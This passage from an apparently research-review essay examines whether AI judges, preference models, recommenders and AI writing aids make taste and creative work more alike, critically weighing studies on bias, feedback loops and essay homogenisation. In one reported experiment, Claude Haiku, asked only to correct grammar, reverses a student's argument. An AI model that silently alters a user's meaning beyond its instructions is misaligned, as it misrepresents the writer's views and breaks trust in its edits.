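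Preference models also share biases. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 100 portraits to strengthen or weaken 40 features one at a time, from bushy eyebrows to pale skin. For four of the five preference models they tested, attractiveness tracked the score more closely than any other feature. The LAION predictor, included as a comparison, did not show this pattern. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), optimising pictures to score higher on two preference models turned people of various races into White people.

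The models seem to have learned the preference for attractive faces from people. In a test with 47 participants, Mannering and colleagues found that people ranked images of attractive faces as better even when all the images were real photographs. The effect was weaker when the instructions asked about image quality instead of personal taste. The fifth preference model, ImageReward, learned from raters whose instructions stressed accuracy and fidelity, and it showed much less of the bias. If the instructions are the reason, developers can change an AI judge's standard considerably by improving the instructions they give its human raters.

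### A judge for each person

An AI judge can adapt to each person's taste instead of applying one standard to everyone. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked 30 people in Japan to rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A chatbot then interviewed each person about their tastes, with 35 questions on topics such as favourite subjects and pictures that had given them goosebumps. The system used the interview and up to 255 of that person's ratings to predict their ratings of the other 45 photographs.

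The system's predictions of a person's ratings were off by 0.549 points on average. Other participants who saw the person's 255 ratings and a summary of the interview predicted less accurately than any of the AI systems tested. For 22 of the 30 people, the system was more accurate than the best of the five humans who tried to predict their ratings. Almost all the human predictors erred towards their own taste. Most of the AI systems also predicted a person's ratings better than the average of everyone else's ratings did, so they must have picked up something about individual taste.

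This is good evidence that AI judges can serve people whose tastes differ. The interview mattered less than the paper's title suggests. An ordinary image-recognition network, adjusted to each person's ratings without an interview, was off by 0.561 points and beat the best human predictor just as often. Most of the accuracy seems to come from having a few hundred of a person's ratings, which most people would never provide.

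The paper's most striking claim is that the system predicted people's ratings better than the same people did when they rated the photographs again two weeks later. Random variation in people's ratings, for example from tiredness, could explain this. The difference between a person's two ratings includes the random variation in both, whereas the error of a prediction based on their settled taste would include only the variation in the first. If the variation in each rating is independent and equally large, the prediction's average error would be about 29% smaller than that of the person's second rating (1 − 1/√2).

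The experiment has other limits, most of which Abe and colleagues acknowledge. All 30 participants were in their twenties, 25 were men, and they rated only photographs. The human predictors were strangers, so a friend or a good bookseller might have done better. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Personal judges would help most where each person can have a different list. A literary prize or a publisher has to choose a few works for everybody. Even so, a magazine could in principle train one judge on each of its editors and look at any story that one judge rated very highly, instead of averaging the judges' ratings.

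### Prizes, publishers and studios

There appears to be no confirmed case of a literary prize using AI to rank its entries. News about AI and prizes is nearly all about whether AI helped write the entries. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that Japan's Hoshi award, which allows AI, received 2,107 entries for its thirteenth round, and that the organisers counted 491 of them as partly made with AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI in some way. The grand prize winner apparently used it only to invent the name of a fictional disease. In October 2026, three French entrepreneurs announced a prize for fiction written with AI but had not yet chosen a jury, The Straits Times reported in *New literary prize launched for books 'written with AI'* (2026).

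Some prizes use AI to check entries. An AI detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text, not how good the text is. But a writer can still lose a prize because of a high score, so the detector somewhat screens entries. *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the Caine Prize now bans AI-generated text and will run a detector on a story only if the writer consents. The prize announced these rules a month after a detector's score had put one writer's $13,000 win under review.

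Publishers, film studios and record labels are harder to assess because they choose projects in private. A publisher could let a model read its unsolicited manuscripts first without any author finding out, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that it isn't happening. Authors rejected this way would be in the same position as the applicants whose proposals CRANE's software turned down, except that they would probably never learn that no person had read their work.

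## Do recommender systems narrow what people see and like?

A streaming service ranks every song in its catalogue again each time somebody opens the app, whereas a publisher judges a manuscript once. Songs ranked higher get more plays, and the service uses those plays to make its next list. A recommender system therefore keeps learning from choices that its own rankings have influenced, unlike LAION's aesthetics predictor, whose weights stayed the same however people reacted to the pictures it passed.

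### How a ranking learns from itself

A music service starts with a record of what each person has played, finished or skipped. One common method, matrix factorisation, gives every listener and every song a short list of numbers and adjusts them until they predict the recorded plays as well as possible. Nobody chooses what the numbers mean. To score a song for a listener, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For a listener with the numbers 0.9 and 0.1, a song with 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while a song with 0.1 and 0.9 scores only 0.18, so the first song ranks higher on that listener's list. People then play some of the listed songs, and the service adds those plays to the record and retrains the system on it.

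A play depends on whether the listener noticed the song as well as on whether they liked it. Suppose an app offers two new songs, A and B, to 1,000 listeners a day, and any listener would enjoy them equally. The top song is played by 10% of listeners and the one below it by 5%, because some people never look further down. On the first day, a coin toss puts A on top, so A gets 100 plays and B gets 50. A system that treats plays as a sign of liking will keep A on top, and after 30 days A has 3,000 plays and B has 1,500. If the app has room for only one song from the second day on, A still reaches 3,000 plays, but B stays at 50.

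More data won't correct this mistake, because each day's plays seem to confirm the ranking. Engineers can correct for position by dividing each song's plays by the share of listeners who play whatever is in that place. Here, 100 / 0.10 and 50 / 0.05 both equal 1,000, so the songs tie. Engineers can also swap the songs at random now and then. This is a form of exploration, which means giving work of uncertain value a chance in order to learn whether it is good. Netflix's recommender does some random exploration, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), so real systems need not reinforce their own rankings as strongly as this one does.

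### Eight charts from the same 48 songs

The classic experiment on visibility and popularity predates modern music streaming. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, most of them from a site for teenagers, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second set of participants at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so each song had eight separate chances to become a hit.

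The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in a random order for each participant, so only the download counts could sway people. The second time, they appeared in one column with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and the ranked column made them more unequal than the grid did. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. The songs that this group liked best rarely did badly in the worlds, and those it liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up with almost any level of success.

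This is good evidence that visible popularity creates more popularity. It is weaker evidence about the effect of position alone, because the second experiment changed the layout and the order together, and the worlds showed download counts in both experiments. Music Lab also did not personalise anything. Its most useful finding about converging tastes may be that participants within a world seemed to agree about which songs were good, but comparing worlds showed that they could easily have agreed on different ones. Outside an experiment, there are no other worlds to compare, so a hit looks like evidence of shared taste.

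*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' apparent popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

### Narrower people or more similar people?

Critics say that recommenders confine each person to a niche, and also that they steer everyone toward the same hits. These are different effects, so they need different measures. Within-person diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, and similarity between people is how much their consumption overlaps. The table shows four podcast listeners. The overlap between two of them is the number of genres they share divided by the number that at least one of them plays.

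| What the app recommends | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Genres per person | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same popular list | news, comedy | news, comedy | news, comedy | news, comedy | 2 | 100% |
| A personal list | news | comedy | sport | history | 1 | 0% |
| Only the biggest hit | news | news | news | news | 1 | 100% |

If the app switches from the popular list to personal lists, each person's listening becomes narrower and the four people become less alike. The reverse can also happen. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes four users who each consume something different until a recommender leads them all to the same two items. Each user's consumption becomes more varied, but all four now consume the same things. The bottom row combines narrower individual listening with greater similarity between people.

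Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) argue in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* that earlier research wrongly assumed a direct trade-off between filter bubbles and homogenization. In their simulation, recommenders that learned from past behaviour drew users toward the same blockbusters and barely changed how varied each user's consumption was. A recommender that suggested the most popular items in every genre did make each user's consumption more varied.

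### Trials and audits on real platforms

Holtz and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on Spotify with 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, half of them saw a shelf on the app's home screen with ten podcasts chosen based on their music history. The other half saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

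Personal recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories each person played was 11.5% lower, and the differences between people were 6.0% greater. This is the same change as from the first row of the table to the second, but much smaller. The personal list also changed who listened at all, so the variety figure is not a clean causal estimate, but the researchers found a similar drop among people they estimated would have listened either way.

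The effect on longer-term habits is less clear. The shelf disappeared as soon as a user played or followed a podcast, so the experiment mainly tested people's first choice. The comparison group played only about one podcast for every 13 users. Personal recommendations also slightly reduced the variety of what people played from other parts of the app, which Holtz and colleagues take as a sign that recommendations may change what people seek out. But variety would also fall if people found a podcast on the shelf and later resumed it from their library.

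Zielnicki and colleagues measured concentration, or how far viewing piles up on a few titles. They modelled the choices of about 2 million US Netflix users over five weeks in 2025, then estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. Their measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. It equals 0.1 when ten titles are equally popular (10 × 0.1²) and 1 when one title has all the viewing.

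| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Change in viewing | Change in concentration (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older personal method (matrix factorisation) | −4% | +37.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

A 42.5% rise in the index means that viewing would spread over the equivalent of about 30% fewer titles (1 / 1.425 = 0.70). The current recommender comes close to random titles on this measure, which is strong evidence against it steering viewers toward a few hits. But personalization does not guarantee a wide spread, since the older method was also personalized and concentrated viewing almost as much as the popular list. The researchers tested a basic, untuned version of the older method, not one that Netflix had run.

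Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, but they checked their model against a randomised experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of how viewers switched between titles correlated with the results at 0.86. However, the model infers each viewer's tastes from what they have already watched, so if years of recommendations shaped those tastes, it treats them as the viewer's own preferences. The study also can't show whether each viewer watches a wider or narrower range.

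Two studies of news found little sign that recommenders narrow what people read. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a randomised test at an established news publisher, where a little personalisation led readers to explore a broader range of content and spend more time reading. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited a mobile news app from January to June 2026 and found that people's clicks were more concentrated than the articles the app recommended to them.

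Someone who clicks five articles can't cover as many subjects as a list of a hundred, so Park compared each person's clicks with an equally small sample of their recommendations. The clicks were still more concentrated, by 0.082 on the HHI, which is about the difference between spreading clicks evenly over four subjects and over three. Of the clicks that Park could check, 11.3% were on an article from that day's recommendation list, compared with 9.1% for lists drawn at random from the day's pool. Most readers apparently found articles through headlines, category tabs and other routes.

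The readers narrowed their own news more than the recommender did, at least by subject. The comparison uses the 251 people who had enough activity. Park measured only the subjects people read about, so someone who read about politics, business and sport from one political angle would appear to read varied news.

Other experiments conflict with the Spotify result. Holtz and colleagues cite a randomised study by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or raised it, while overall sales became more concentrated. The results may differ partly because some studies count items and others count categories. A listener who goes from one true-crime podcast to five hears a wider range of podcasts but no more categories.

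### Two years of simulated retraining

Experiments that last weeks can't show what a feedback loop does over years. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly for two years, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and listening on the music site Last.fm. It varied how often the simulated users followed a recommendation, from never to always.

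In the shopping data, three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users when users went from never following recommendations to always following them. In the music data, the largest rise was about 15%, and one recommender made listeners slightly less alike. Users who followed recommendations more often also consumed a more varied mix than users who followed them less, especially in music.

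However, each simulated user's consumption became less varied over the two years. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, but it happened at every rate of following recommendations they tested, including zero. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from how the simulated users choose for themselves. When they ignore the recommender, 40% of the items they consider are their own past favourites, so they would tend to settle into habits anyway.

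In an earlier simulation, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), similarity between users rose by as much as 110%, again with large differences between recommenders. These figures show what could happen under particular assumptions. The music data came from 366 listeners between 2006 and 2008, before most people streamed music.

### From what people play to what they like

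All these studies measure what people play, click or buy, which may differ from what they like. In *Because You Watched*, Chapman and Abraham (2025) review research on how streaming recommenders affect aesthetic choice and call the question "scientifically largely unexplored". They found too little evidence for a systematic review, so they drew instead on philosophy, psychology and studies of food choice. They advise against judging the effect until there is more evidence.

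The review suggests that recommenders could change someone's taste without strongly influencing any single choice. Choosing a film is a low-stakes decision, but many such choices add up to habits and expectations. The review also warns against treating all repetition as narrowing, because people rewatch a favourite series for comfort or to understand it better.

People don't reliably judge how much recommenders influence them. In one study that Chapman and Abraham cite, users said they followed friends, family and colleagues most and algorithms least, yet about 80% of Netflix viewing comes through recommendations, according to Chapman and Abraham's review. That figure probably overstates the influence, since a recommender often lists what people would have chosen anyway. Netflix recommends titles to people who are already keener on them, and Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that this explains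 about half of the extra viewing a title gets from those people compared with average users who don't see it recommended. Experiments that ask people for their own judgments before and after they see a machine's would test changes in taste more directly.

### A standard set by rule

A platform can also decide what to recommend without learning from what people play. The French streaming service Deezer leaves every track that it detects as fully AI-generated out of its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It excluded more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, an October announcement on the company's site. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer (2026) says listeners can still find these tracks, which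 carry a label. By the end of 2026, a switch will let users remove them from search results too.

Deezer's reasons for this rule are fraud and royalties, not how a track sounds. Up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell AI-generated songs from human-made ones in a blind test. The rule applies one standard to every listener, whatever their taste, but people can read that standard and argue with it, unlike the weights inside a recommender.

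The effect on human musicians depends on the detector's accuracy. If they upload about as many tracks a day as AI tools do, a detector that wrongly flags one human track in a thousand as AI-generated would exclude about 90 human tracks a day from recommendations.

The policy also affects the evidence about what people want. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and much of that is fraud. Deezer doesn't recommend these tracks, so, like song B, they get few chances to attract listeners. Nobody can tell from these figures how popular they would be if Deezer treated them like other music.

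### Compared with one schedule for everyone

In the mass-media era, a few broadcasters, record labels and critics chose what millions of people saw and heard. Some critics remember the decades from the 1950s to the 1990s as a time when everybody shared the same songs and programmes. Others call this a myth, because many people never watched even the biggest hits.

The popular lists in the Spotify and Netflix studies are a rough stand-in for a single schedule, since they offered the same things to everyone, or to everyone of a similar age in one country. In both studies, personal lists made choices more varied across the group. Compared with a single schedule, then, a good recommender probably makes what people consume less alike. None of these studies compared recommenders with record shops, local radio presenters and friends with strong opinions, and the result might be different there.

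A single schedule may also have given each viewer a more varied mix of programs than a personal list does. Someone with one channel might watch a documentary between two comedies and find they liked it, while a personal list could offer them a third comedy. The Spotify result gives some support to this idea, but it came from a comparison with a popular list, not with a schedule that an editor had deliberately mixed.

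Recommenders may spread one standard even when they give everyone different lists. Broadcasters had several reasons for choosing a programme, including public service, prestige and an editor's own enthusiasm. A recommender that optimises for the next play applies that one aim to every user. A difficult album that most people abandon at first but come to love a year later would rank low even for two users whose lists have nothing in common.

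## Does AI make the work being judged more alike?

Recommender systems and AI markers judge existing work. The people who make the next song or essay can respond to those judgments, and many now use AI to make it.

Suppose a short-story competition switches to an AI judge, and the stories on the next shortlist are more alike than those on the last. Many entrants may have drafted with the same chatbot (shared assistance). The judge may have picked similar stories from a varied pile (selection). Or entrants may have guessed what an AI judge likes and written that (anticipation). The organisers would need to know which it was, because replacing the judge would not stop entrants from using the same chatbot. Most of the evidence concerns shared assistance, which can make work more alike even when every judge is human, so we can learn little from it about the effects of AI judging.

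Similarity is hard to measure, since two stories can share a plot without sharing a sentence. Researchers often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked people whether the two chatbot answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding-based measures correlated with the majority's judgments at about 0.8, and word overlap at about 0.65. Only 22 people took part, and they agreed least about creative writing. Jain and colleagues also point out that similarity is sometimes desirable. Everyone who asks how many divisors 196 has should get the same number, but a chatbot shouldn't answer every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke.

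### When the chatbot writes the essay

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that people who could use ideas from a language model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. If that holds generally, each writer has a reason to use the model even though their work as a whole becomes less varied.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The experiment appears in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, along with their study of AI-written peer reviews. A random 55 people could use the chatbot GPT-4o mini however they liked, and the other 45 could not. About half of the 55 let it write a large part of the essay. The rest asked it for information or advice, or didn't use it.

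Heavy chatbot users were 68.9% more likely to write a neutral essay than people without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster apart from the others, while the lighter users' essays looked much like the unaided ones.

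This result is weaker because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot answer. Comparing everyone who had access to the chatbot with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but would probably show a smaller difference, since only half used it much. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged which essays were neutral. "It depends" is a good answer to this question, but a teacher who sets it to find out what each student thinks would learn less from balanced essays.

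Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the unaided writers rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. The heavy users would therefore be unlikely to stop using AI on their own.

### Asking only for better grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether people could avoid these effects by writing the essay themselves and asking AI only to edit it. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay by hand after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to fixing only the grammar.

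The students' own revisions changed the meaning of their essays a little, in many different directions. The AI revisions changed it much more and moved the essays toward the same region of the map, where no student's essay had been. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%, while students changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than about 5%. Using "I" and "we" less makes an essay sound less like one person's opinion.

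In one draft, a student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but it reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which the new reason contradicts.

This is good evidence that AI editing can change what people say, and that different companies' models change it in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence that the essays became more alike. If every essay moved the same distance in the same direction, any two would be as far apart as before. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the AI revisions were also less diverse, but rely heavily on two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances. The models also made their changes in one go, whereas a student might have noticed the reversed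 argument and rejected the edit.

### Better essays, and closer together

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, directly measured how much essays differ from one another. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays, about either car-free cities or the US Electoral College, in three ways. One prompt asked only for an improved essay, another asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs, and the last told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 mini also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, bringing the total to 6,875.

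GPT-5 then scored every essay on several features. It gave the rewritten essays average quality scores between 4.23 and 4.74 out of 6, compared with 2.69 for the students' originals. The table shows how much the variance of the other scores changed from the originals. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a fall means the essays became more alike on that feature.

| Feature | "Improve" prompt | Specific instructions | "Rewrite in your own way" |
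|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (links between ideas) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The essays converged most in cohesion. Before being rewritten with the "improve" prompt, the least cohesive third averaged 2.09 out of 5 and the most cohesive third 3.49. Afterwards, the two groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12. The weak essays caught up, which might please a writing teacher, but a marker would learn almost nothing from the new versions about which students could connect their ideas.

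The convergence in structure is less welcome. The 34 essays with the most original structures fell from an average score of 2.86 to 2.05, while the 505 with the least original structures rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Some of this change would appear even if GPT-5 simply rescored the essays as first written, because very high and very low scores are partly luck, but the variance in scores fell under all three prompts.

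On both topics, vague prompts made the essays more alike in depth of argument, and specific prompts made them differ more. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation comes from how people use AI, not from AI itself. That seems right for depth of argument, but the essays became more alike in cohesion whatever prompt they tried. Movement between claims and examples, the last row of the table, became more varied in the essays on car-free cities but slightly less varied in those on the Electoral College.

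The spread of scores is also only a rough guide to how similar the essays' content is, since two essays can both score 4 for cohesion and argue opposite things. The wider spread for viewpoints means that essays differed more in how many viewpoints they weighed, not that students' opinions became more varied.

The scoring may also exaggerate the convergence. AI markers tend to give similar marks, and in this experiment GPT-5 scored texts by a smaller model from the same family. Inoshita and colleagues checked that its scores were stable, but left a comparison with human experts to later work. Although the paper's title mentions "student thinking", no students used AI in the experiment, so the results show what happens when people submit whatever the model returns.

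### One assistant or two?

A 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He did involve people. Inoshita and colleagues report that those who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, produced more similar essays than those who wrote alone.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second assistant would prevent this. Participants each wrote an argumentative piece and a creative piece of about 200–300 words, with five minutes for each. Some wrote alone. Others had one assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which gave comments of at most 50 words. A third group had both models, which commented on different aspects of the writing. For the creative piece, one commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure and pacing.

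The researchers used a model to extract the main points of each piece, then used embeddings to score how similar the points were. A higher score means different people's ideas were more alike.

| Condition | Similarity of ideas | Gain in quality over writing alone (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two specialised assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

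The rise of 0.013 with one assistant was statistically significant but small. Because the assistants gave only brief comments, the small rise fits Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that people who used a chatbot lightly wrote much like people without one.

With two assistants, the similarity was almost the same as for people writing alone, but this doesn't establish that two assistants are better than one. The difference between the two groups with AI was not significant (p = 0.065), so it could reasonably be due to chance. The second group also used models from two companies, each with a specialised role, and one model playing both roles might have done just as well. Only 247 of the 419 recruits produced two usable essays, and more of those with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused.

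The experiment may also understate how alike people's work becomes when everyone uses the same assistant, because some writers in the one-assistant group used Claude and others used GPT-5.2. A school that gave every student the same model might see more convergence, but Kumar and colleagues did not report similarity separately for each model.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

Experiments like these last minutes, whereas people outside them edit, argue with co-authors and ignore advice. Kosch and colleagues looked for convergence in the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. They compared the 2021–2023 papers with those from 2024–2026, the first whose authors could have used widely available AI tools.

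Vocabulary became 18.9% more varied on a measure that accounts for text length, and the variation in sentence length did not change. But both measures describe variety within a single paper, and a thousand papers could all use the same wide vocabulary.

The researchers also tested directly whether the papers had become more alike. They drew 25 papers from each year, took the first 2,000 words of each and calculated what share of the four-word sequences appeared in at least two papers, repeating this 60 times with different draws. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, was between 0.42% and 0.45% every year from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026. The 2021 papers were submitted more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the rise. If AI were steadily making papers more alike, the share should have been highest in 2026.

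The style still changed a great deal. Given one paper from each period, a program that looked only at common words such as "of" and "across" could pick out the later one 86% of the time. For a split in 2014, the same method was right only 58% of the time. Papers also became harder to read, although this began before AI tools. So CHI authors' writing moved in the same direction without becoming more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues' finding of a shared direction leaves open the same possibility.

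Some of AI's influence may also be temporary. The word "delve", which early chatbots used often, appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Kosch and colleagues suspect it declined because newer models use it less.

The CHI result does not prove that AI assistance has no homogenising effect. Nobody knows which authors used AI, and the conference grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, so new authors with their own styles could have hidden some convergence. The result also covers only style, not ideas. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who used AI published more and gained more citations, while science as a whole studied a narrower range of topics. Kosch and colleagues themselves cite Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts from various fields, which found that writing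 had become more uniform while its core content stayed the same.

### When one judge picks the winners

Selection can make successful work more alike even if nobody changes how they write. Suppose each story in a competition has a score for plot and another for language, and the two scores are unrelated and both follow a bell curve. If a judge who cares only about plot shortlists the best tenth, the spread of plot scores on the shortlist will be about 41% of the spread among all entries, while language scores will vary as much as before. If one judge who cares only about plot and another who cares only about language each choose a twentieth of the entries, the spread of each score on the combined shortlist will be about 28% wider than among all entries. Real judges' tastes rarely differ so completely, but the example shows that judges with different tastes can keep a shortlist varied.

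The evidence that AI judges make work more alike is indirect. The most direct evidence is Taylor and colleagues' audit of LAION's aesthetics predictor. The WikiArt pictures that the predictor scored highest were mostly cityscapes, portraits and landscapes, and were much less varied than the whole collection. But people might also have favoured landscapes, and the audit did not include a human panel for comparison.

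*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and a language model scored stories on 11 dimensions of creativity. People wrote some of the stories and AI models wrote the others, and neither the human judges nor the AI judge knew which were which. The AI judge preferred the AI-written stories. On some dimensions it gave every AI-written story the same score, even though the stories came from different models, and its scores for the human-written stories were lower and more varied. The paper treats the preference as a bias and contrasts it with the human judges' scores.

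Tests that used only AI-written answers couldn't detect this shared preference for AI writing. If AI-written stories tend to resemble one another and an AI judge prefers them, it will shortlist similar stories, and entrants who let a chatbot write will win more often. But neither the story test nor the LAION audit compared the works one shared judge would choose with those several different people would choose.

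### Writing for an imagined judge

Students learned to pad essays for older scoring engines because they knew that length earned marks. People usually know much less about a modern AI judge, but they still have ideas about what will score well. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people presenting themselves to an employer or college tended to emphasise their analytical side and play down intuition and emotion when they believed that AI would assess them.

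In one of the studies, 1,138 people described how they approach tasks, on a scale where 7 is the most analytical. Those who expected no assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor 5.60 and those who expected AI 5.85. So people adjusted their answers for human assessors too, but more for AI. With a hypothetical pass mark of 6, 27% of participants would have got the job only under AI assessment. Some of them might have had different results on two attempts anyway, because people's answers vary from day to day.

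The shift seems to come from a belief about AI. It disappeared when Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down reasons why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. Telling applicants that AI would do the first assessment but a human would make the final decision reduced the shift but didn't remove it. A smaller test with 278 freelancers applying for a real job found a similar pattern, although the researchers couldn't guarantee that the freelancers were randomly assigned to one of the two job adverts.

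None of this shows that the applicants became more alike. If one applicant moves from 3 to 4 on the scale and another from 6 to 7, both look more analytical, but the gap between them stays the same. It would narrow only if intuitive people changed more than analytical ones. In Goergen and colleagues' summary for Harvard Business Review, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) describes candidates as presenting a "potentially more homogeneous" version of themselves. This is a reasonable guess, but the studies didn't measure it.

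Expecting an AI judge can also change the work people produce. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs and told them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge the results. A caption in the top 30% earned an extra dollar. People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters versus 229) in less time. Among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave higher scores to those written for a human judge.

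The people who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions also pasted text into 20.1% of them, compared with 10.4% for the others. Pasting is a rough sign of outside help, often from a chatbot, so an AI judge may lead more people to rely on the same tools. However, the difference comes from a small number of people. The 26 participants who pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions account for roughly three-quarters of all the pasting. Almog and colleagues did not measure whether the captions became more alike.

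Their participants also seem to have guessed wrong about which judges rewarded longer captions. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's score by about 1 point out of 9 with the human graders, but by only half a point with ChatGPT. The people who wrote longer captions for the AI would have gained more by writing longer ones for the humans. A mistaken guess can still make work more alike if most people share it. Publishing the judge's real standard would correct the guess but also give everyone the same target.

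## Do people's own judgments move toward the machine's?

A job applicant who emphasizes her analytical side for an AI assessor may still think as she did before. Tastes converge only if people's own judgments change, and showing this would take three findings. After contact with an AI, people would have to judge works differently even when they hadn't seen the AI's verdict on them. The change would have to last after they stopped using the AI. Different people's judgments would also have to shift in the same direction and end up closer together.

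Suppose a magazine editor sees an AI score beside every short story for a year. If she accepts a story because its score is high, she is taking advice. If she then loses access to the scores and rejects the rambling, funny stories she used to love, her taste has changed. If editors at ten other magazines have also stopped liking such stories, the editors' tastes have converged. The evidence gets thinner at each step, and most of it concerns judgments other than taste.

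### Sad faces and happy faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on the first step, with 1,401 participants in all. In the main one, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

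The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. The same network was right 96% of the time when trained on the correct answers, so it could do the task. The exaggeration came from the human answers, which were right only 63% of the time. A program trained to match unreliable answers can match more of them by favoring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training a network on answers that were random apart from a slight excess of "sad". It classified every set as sad, which is the best strategy when there is nothing else to learn. When they switched 3% of the correct answers to "sad" and trained the network on those, its bias stayed at 3%.

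Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, also shifted, from 50.7% sad in the first 50 trials with the network to 61.4% in the last 50.

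Another group went through the same procedure with human partners, who had learned from the original participants' answers. These partners said "sad" about 55% of the time. Participants changed their minds in only 11% of disagreements with them, and the share of "sad" among participants' own first answers barely moved, from 50.6% beforehand to 51.5%.

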